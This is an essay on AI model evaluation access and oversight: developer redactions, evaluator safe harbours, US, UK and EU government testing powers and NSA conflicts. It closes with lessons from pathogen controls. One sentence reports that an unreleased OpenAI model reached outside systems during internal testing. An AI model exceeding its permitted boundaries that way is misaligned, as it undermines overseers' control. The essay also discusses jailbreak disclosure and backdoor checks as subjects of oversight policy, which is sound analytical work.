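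A second review, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drew on much deeper access. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic's public report in August had said the speed-up was less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that exceeding two "seems plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

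The public and private versions don't contradict each other. But the company's public report treated a line as still ahead, and a reader deciding how urgently to act would want to know that the company thought it might already have crossed it.

### Who decides what to publish

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

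The benchmark analysis that remained public gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. Readers can't tell how far the hidden evidence justified settling on two. The assessment shows how much a developer may consider too sensitive to publish, but it isn't a fair test of Anthropic's promise to METR to keep redactions narrow, because work on it began two months before that promise.

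Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to the company about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A parliamentary committee may be the wrong place for trade secrets, but White didn't offer in the letter to show the material to AISI either.

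Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because, if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient, and developers can safely hire a lenient evaluator. Publication also lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make full transparency impossible.

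An evaluator should always be free to publish its conclusions, its methods, how much access and time it had, which requests the developer refused and whether redactions affected the result. None of this would help an attacker much. A working jailbreak should go to the developer first, with a deadline so that the developer can't suppress it. The EU's code allows publication to be delayed for at most 30 working days after release, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Details that would help someone build a weapon should go to the developer and the relevant government agency, and may have to stay secret permanently.

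Commercial secrets are the hardest category, because the same training data may be both the best evidence of a risk and what a rival most wants. At present the developer mostly decides what can be disclosed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

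A modest improvement would be to let a safety institute read the redacted passages and state publicly whether the developer's reason for each redaction was genuine. The developer would keep its secrets but would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result among them. The institute would need to protect the material, and some developers will doubt that it can.

### Researchers who aren't on the list

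METR is now embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. If it overlooks a risk, two of the leading developers may overlook it too. A short approved list also favours organisations that can afford a security team and spare six people for months, which few university groups can. Foreign researchers must also convince an American company that their own government won't pressure them. Yet they may be the most likely to notice that safeguards fail in a language the developer hardly tested.

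Shayne Longpre and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers' terms of service forbid much of what a tester has to do, so researchers acting in good faith risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The companies' own programmes were a poor substitute because they reached few people and weren't independent. The paper proposed a legal safe harbour and a technical one to protect researchers' accounts.

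Signatories to the EU's code have promised something similar. After releasing a model that poses systemic risk, they are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against testing or publication, provided that the evaluator doesn't endanger the public, misuse confidential user data or ignore the disclosure policy. The developer still chooses the evaluators, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers may see a large social media platform's data, and the platform has to provide it. A similar programme for AI could vet academics once and give them access to several developers' models.

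The security objection to adding testers is that each one has a login that could be stolen, and the breach of Mythos Preview required only one login. Under a safe harbour, nobody can tell whether a tester is acting in good faith until after the event, and someone preparing an attack would readily claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and to leave no gap in liability when someone causes harm.

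That reply is strong for unmitigated versions of the newest models, but it is weak for models already on sale. Anyone can buy access to Fable, so protecting the academics who attack its safeguards adds little risk, as long as they report jailbreaks privately first. For a restricted model, an unapproved researcher could send a test to an approved evaluator, which would run it and return the scores. This would be slower than direct access, and the researcher couldn't follow up an odd answer with a new question. But it would let many more people choose what gets tested without giving them access to the model.

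## How governments obtain access to a developer's model

Private evaluators can test a restricted model only if its developer lets them. Governments can also ask for access, as the American and British safety institutes do, or pass a law that requires the developer to provide it, as the European Union has done.

| Arrangement | What the government can get | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
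| CAISI's agreements (US) | What the developer agrees to, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | No known penalty |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Use of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
| AISI's agreements (UK) | What the developer agrees to | Before and after release | No penalty |
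| Article 92 of the AI Act (EU) | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

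NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

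This is better access than most private evaluators get. But although developers frequently provide an unmitigated version, they can decline to. The announcement also mentions no minimum testing time and doesn't commit CAISI to publishing its results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented Trump's latest AI order. Officials were also fighting over which body should review the most powerful models.

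Governments need agreements with developers only for closed models. CAISI and AISI could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without the company's permission because anyone can download its weights. However, a government that waits until the weights are released gets no early warning of the model's dangers.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second voluntary scheme, for models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

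1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure its cyber capabilities with a classified set of benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, decides whether the model is covered. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
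3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order says that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's role is also small. The agencies designing the scheme must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the NSA director can designate a model without consulting anyone from Commerce. CAISI, which has done more than 40 evaluations, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

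BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says an earlier draft from May gave the government much longer, up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, also gives 90 days. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to the version leaked on 22 May.

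Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum for outside testing. Fourteen days would have allowed only ten working days. But the partners who protect hospitals and power grids have to wait while the government tests, and thirty days is a sixth of a six-month lead over open-weight models. The order doesn't say which version of the model the government gets, but thirty days seems a reasonable compromise provided that it gets a working, unmitigated version on the first day.

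The scheme is less voluntary than it sounds, because the government has other powers over developers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that later in June the government effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. In July it worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model.

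The order's sentence about licensing limits only the section it appears in, not powers under other laws. A developer that has seen a rival's product disappear from sale has a strong reason to cooperate. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions.

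### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

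*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but private, while the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework should set the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for the government's 30 days of access. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

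Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but on 4 August, the day of the briefing, Semafor's sources said these companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies reviewed an early draft. Forlini wrote that those at the briefing included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

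Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that wasn't invited to the briefing also has to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms.

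The government has good reasons to classify the benchmarks. Published questions would soon end up in training data, and they might show attackers which techniques worry the government. But it could publish the testing procedure without revealing the questions, including how long a test takes, who may use the model during that time and how a developer can contest a designation.

In late September the White House chose another voluntary arrangement. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors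 by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment should bring in more private evaluators, but because it is only "morally binding", it gives the government no right to test a model itself.

### The United Kingdom

AISI also tests by agreement. No statute entitles it to see a model, and it can't fine a developer that refuses. In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on their consent.

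AISI has obtained a lot by consent, including access to the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off and details of how developers' classifiers score its attacks. A company may well be more open with researchers than with a regulator that could use the same information to fine it. AISI also has skills that developers want.

But a developer can withdraw its consent when access becomes inconvenient. AISI had no legal power to demand access when Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. A British law would only partly solve this, because most of the leading developers are American and could delay selling a model in the UK. They would be less willing to give up the European Union, a much larger market.

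### The European Union's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents the Commission has obtained are not enough to tell. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's AI Office carries out the evaluation after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

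The Commission can ask for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations by name. The wording seems broad enough to cover them, and checking for a hidden backdoor might well require them, but a developer could argue that a particular request goes further than necessary. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and possible fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, and can also restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

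The Commission may appoint experts to do the work, including members of the scientific panel, but they must be independent of AI providers. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people, such as evaluators who now have desks and equipment at Anthropic.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its long postponements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and it appears to have left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission does not seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 in the first four months of enforcement.

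The Commission's power can be effective even if unused, provided developers cooperate to avoid its use. Its main weakness is that the Act has no waiting period before release, so a developer can put a new model on sale without first offering it to the Commission. CAISI has weaker legal rights but sometimes gets access to models months earlier, when the developer can still change its plans.

Article 92 is unusual because it covers the model itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among US states and other governments that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A published framework lets officials check a developer's promises, but they would still need access to the model to find out what it can do.

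### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
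|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revised in November | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

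The SAFE AI Act would give the government the deepest access. Government evaluators would test models before the developer deployed them, even for internal use. Most current arrangements focus on release to customers, although an unreleased OpenAI model has already reached outside systems during internal testing. The Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists further powers, including civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

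The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, if AISI's estimate of the lag still holds, people will probably be able to download models as good at hacking as today's restricted ones. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

They describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect write into law what the administration already does. That description is awkward for the White House, whose own order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it fits what happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One advantage of a written law over the present approach is that developers would know in advance what they had to show and could probably challenge a refusal in court.

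The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Its July version created an under secretary of commerce to license the independent verifiers and gave that official 180 days to write the main rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. It also let officials suspend a model's development or deployment. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

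The November version instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new bill. A federal minimum would leave room for California's latest proposals, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

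The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another plan for required tests, notes that a requirement has real force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, though a government that does all the testing itself loses the second opinion of private evaluators.

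The bills' prospects are uncertain. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber (290 and 67 votes if every member votes), so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

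### When the tester also wants to use the model

The June order puts the NSA, a spy agency, in charge of deciding which models are dangerous. The NSA also has a reason to want those models, because a model that breaks into networks is useful for espionage. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

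If the agency testing a model also wants to use it, that could affect the test in several ways. The government's early access begins when a model is designated as covered, so an agency that wanted the model would have a reason to set the threshold low. Once it had the model, it might not disclose the software flaws the model helped it find, and Project Glasswing's results suggest that even 30 days would be enough to find many. An agency that had come to rely on a model might also be slow to report a problem that would take it out of service. These incentives would lead the agency to exaggerate some dangers and play down others, so outsiders couldn't correct for them by assuming its verdicts were always too cautious or always too relaxed.

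The NSA has kept a software flaw secret before. It exploited the flaw, which was in Microsoft Windows, for years before somebody stole and published the attack tool it had built. In May 2017 criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused an AI model it was testing, but its tests are classified, so any misuse might not become public.

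Defenders of the NSA's role reply that only the security agencies have the classified knowledge a good test requires. This argument is strong for cyber tests, because judging how dangerous an attack is requires knowing how well important targets are defended and what hostile states can already do. If a model rediscovers a method that a foreign intelligence service has used for years, an outside evaluator would overestimate how much the model adds to that service's abilities.

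But the agencies need this knowledge to write the questions and interpret the answers, and they can do both without controlling access to the model or choosing who gets it next. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing with specialists from other agencies. In Britain, the NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, while AISI ran the test and published the results. The government's main expertise on some dangers also lies outside the NSA. For example, the Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, knows more about nuclear weapons design.

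### Separating the roles

The United States could give CAISI the lead and still use the NSA's expertise. CAISI would sign the agreement with the developer and control the logins. The NSA would supply secret test questions and lend analysts, who would work under CAISI's rules and lose their access when the test ended. A secure enclave could hide the questions from the developer. If the NSA wanted the model for its own operations, it would have to apply separately, so the developer would know what it was agreeing to.

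Testers should report any software flaws they find to whoever maintains the software, unless officials outside the testing team approve an exception. The US government already has a process for deciding when to keep a flaw secret, but the NSA runs its secretariat. An inspector general or a congressional committee should also be able to read a log of every test session.

The order says that restrictions on "use" should apply to the government's access, so the framework may already forbid agencies to use a model for operations during the 30 days. If it does, the White House could improve matters by publishing that clause, which would require no new law and reveal nothing about the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions, and it seems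 fair to apply the same standard to the government's tests.

All three bills would give Commerce the lead, which creates a different conflict. The department promotes American business, and CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the government. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974. An independent AI regulator would avoid the conflict but take longer to build. Until one exists, publishing results would make it harder for CAISI to be lenient with the companies it works with, which is a good reason to let it resume its public reports.

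Separation could also make the tests worse if the NSA kept its best questions from an office it trusted less. The government could reduce that risk by giving more CAISI staff high security clearances and having them work alongside NSA analysts on the benchmarks. That would be slower than letting the NSA run everything, but CAISI could then judge for itself whether the NSA's threshold was reasonable.

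## How dangerous pathogens are held and shared

Governments were deciding who could handle dangerous microbes long before they faced the same question about testing AI models. Researchers need live smallpox virus to test drugs against it and anthrax bacteria to develop vaccines, but any laboratory that holds a sample could release it by accident or have it stolen. The rules differ greatly by microbe. Governments confine the smallpox virus to two sites, the United States licenses a few hundred laboratories to hold other dangerous microbes, and an international agreement is meant to keep countries sharing influenza samples.

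### Two sites for the smallpox virus

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980. WHO has approved only two collections of the virus, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

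The two centres can't decide on their own what to do with the virus. They propose studies to an international committee that oversees all research on live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In November 2024 the committee backed further work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests, but wanted the work on tests to use as little live virus as possible (WHO, *Progress reports*, 2025).

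A WHO-led team inspects each site every two years. In 2019, one international team was to inspect both sites using the same protocol, which covers 16 elements of laboratory risk management (WHO (2019)). On the latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to make some improvements (WHO (2026)). WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to VECTOR in November 2025, and the previous one was in September 2023. Russia has therefore continued to admit inspectors during its war in Ukraine.

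The inspectors can check only the collections they know about, and the inventories that both centres file with WHO list only what each centre knows it has. In July 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom on a government campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. CDC found that some still contained live virus.

WHO also controls the virus's DNA. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) says that under rules from 1994, only CDC and VECTOR could store and distribute cloned fragments, and they kept a register of them. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported a later proposal to let other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. WHO's rules now let institutions other than CDC and VECTOR hold at most 20% each. Five institutions could still hold the whole genome between them,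 so WHO also has to know which part each one holds.

### The argument over destroying it

In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that the two centres should destroy their stocks of smallpox virus in June 1999. When WHO consulted its expert committee again in January 1999, five of the nine members wanted to keep to that date, two favoured destroying the stocks later, with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep the virus. The Assembly postponed the decision. In 2002 it allowed "further, temporary" retention because the research would not be finished that year, according to its *Smallpox eradication* (2002).

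The United States and Russia still hold stocks of the smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly endorsed keeping them again in 2024 and plans its next review by 2029. The two countries have argued for keeping the stocks, while other countries want them destroyed, as Dawn reported from one heated session.

In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement, a group of health campaigners, argued for winding down research on live smallpox virus. It said a 2011 review had found the programme near its end, so the number of projects should have been falling towards zero, but it was rising. According to Medical Brief, the National Academies disagreed in 2024, concluding that researchers would need live virus for the foreseeable future to check diagnostic tests and develop better vaccines and drugs. The research has contributed to two approved antiviral drugs for smallpox, and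 some of it has also helped against mpox, a related disease that is still spreading.

But a custodian that wants to keep something can nearly always think of another useful experiment. The same could happen with a withdrawn AI model. The smallpox case suggests that a review date won't settle whether to keep the model unless the parties have agreed beforehand what would count as finishing the research.

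### Licensing laboratories, people and shipments

The United States controls about 60 other dangerous agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and plague, through the Federal Select Agent Program. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces the history of the program's rules. Its author, Stephen Morse of the CDC, co-chaired the committee that designed the first ones. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection by passing off his home as a laboratory. No law stopped a private citizen from owning the bacteria, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

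The first rules took effect in 1997 and covered only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent. The FBI discovered this gap while investigating the anthrax letters of 2001, when it asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the strain in the letters. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its samples since before 1997 and never shipped any did not have to register. A 2002 law extended the rules to possession.

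CDC and the Department of Agriculture now run the program together. It works like this:

1. A laboratory applies to register, listing the agents it wants, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must usually renew every three years.
2. The FBI checks each person's records for things that bar access by law, such as a serious conviction or being in the country illegally. A clear result lasts three years.
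3. A laboratory needs approval before each transfer or import, and only a registered laboratory can receive the agent.
4. Inspectors return, sometimes unannounced. The program can suspend or revoke a registration.
5. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. That year the program carried out 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers and barred 18 people. It received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems. The program also received 273 reports of releases, which include spills and needle pricks, and none of these made anyone ill.

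An earlier analysis that Morse cites found no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. This is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

The rules originally treated every agent on the list alike, which made it needlessly hard to work with the milder ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents most open to deliberate misuse. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. They also need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and yearly briefings on insider threats. Just over half of the organisations, 119 of the 230, are registered for Tier 1.

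Some experiments also need separate approval, including ones that would make an agent resistant to drugs. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the program refused 60 of 91 such experiments between 2006 and 2013. In 2024 the program received two requests and approved both.

The program must review its list at least every two years, and it sometimes removes agents. The Federal Register (2024) announced the removal of five, effective January 2025. They included three species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents most often registered with CDC.

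### Influenza samples in exchange for vaccines

With influenza, the main worry is too little sharing. The virus changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples from wherever people are catching it. For decades, a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO collected samples from national health authorities and passed them to manufacturers for free.

In early 2007 Indonesia, which by then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, refused to share its samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies were using free Indonesian samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The complaint was reasonable, but withholding the virus also made it harder for anyone, including Indonesia, to notice if H5N1 began to spread easily between people.

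The dispute took four years to settle. WHO Watch's *13.08 Smallpox eradication* (2011) lists "sharing of influenza viruses and access to vaccines and other benefits" as a single item on the Assembly's agenda for May 2011. The resulting Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework links the two by contract. Countries are expected to send samples of potentially pandemic viruses to the network. A manufacturer that wants them must promise something in return, such as giving WHO a share of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or selling WHO that share at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the network also pay towards its running costs.

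The vaccine promises take effect only in an influenza pandemic, and the last one was in 2009, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would keep them. A company that can design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never need a physical sample, and countries have disagreed about what it would then owe under the framework. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 extends the same principle to other pathogens but leaves the terms to a separate annex.

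### How the controls failed

The anthrax letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores had come from.

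If the department was right, the attacker worked with anthrax as part of his job, and an FBI records check would probably not have stopped him. Of the 18 people barred in 2024, seven were in the country illegally and six had serious convictions. A long-serving government scientist is unlikely to fall into either group. Yet researchers in a survey that Morse cites considered the records check the most effective part of the rules. The continuing assessments for Tier 1 agents address the insider threat more directly, but they depend on people noticing that a colleague has become dangerous and being willing to report it.

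In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax spores in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway had accidentally sent live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about a decade. Investigators tested 33 batches in which Dugway staff thought they had killed the spores, and found live spores in 17. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

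These shipments needed no approval because the rules on transfers don't apply to dead pathogens. The system of licences and approvals therefore depended on whether Dugway's method of killing spores worked, and Dugway itself checked whether it did. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to validate their methods and keep records of each use.

In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, while working on a safer smallpox vaccine. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) described this as crossing "an important Rubicon", because it was the first time anyone had built a virus of that family from scratch. The scientist had not needed a sample of the virus. If someone could do the same with smallpox, guarding the two laboratories that store it would not be enough to keep it from returning.

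In June 2015, WHO convened an Independent Advisory Group on synthetic biology and smallpox. The group found that cheap, widely available genome synthesis had raised the risk of smallpox returning, and it wanted WHO to urgently revise its rules on DNA fragments.

American rules cover some synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law paper, points out that they apply only to whole genomes and so miss shorter dangerous sequences. Many of the listed agents also occur in nature, where someone with training could find them. Morse accepts that the rules help less in those cases and may create a false sense of security. The case for guarding existing stocks is strongest for agents that are hard to get any other way.

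### What the rules cost researchers

Scientists warned that the 2002 law would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, tested this by analysing research on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the law. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and compared the number of papers with US research funding. The last column follows from Morse's figures for papers per million dollars.

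| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But research on the control also became more expensive, and dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported that the control figures stayed the same, which would make the adjustment unnecessary. Morse's account is more detailed and gives actual numbers, so the lower, adjusted estimates seem safer.

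Even those figures probably overstate how much the rules hindered research. Funding for biodefence rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly receives much more money may well produce fewer papers per dollar for a while. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research involved, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories.

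Most of the other feared harms did not occur. The number of papers rose, new researchers joined the field, and the work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. But more authors also left, which did not happen in the control group. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax research. That anthrax research did not involve live, virulent bacteria, so the rules on holding the agent do not obviously explain the decline.

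*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) examines the University of California's tightening of laboratory safety rules after a research assistant died in 2008. Unlike the rules discussed above, these did not involve vetting people or approving shipments. The paper compares laboratories that used chemical and biological substances with ones that did only theory or computing, and finds that publication rates did not change significantly. This does not necessarily contradict Dias and colleagues, who also found that output held up, because Galasso and colleagues did not measure output per dollar.

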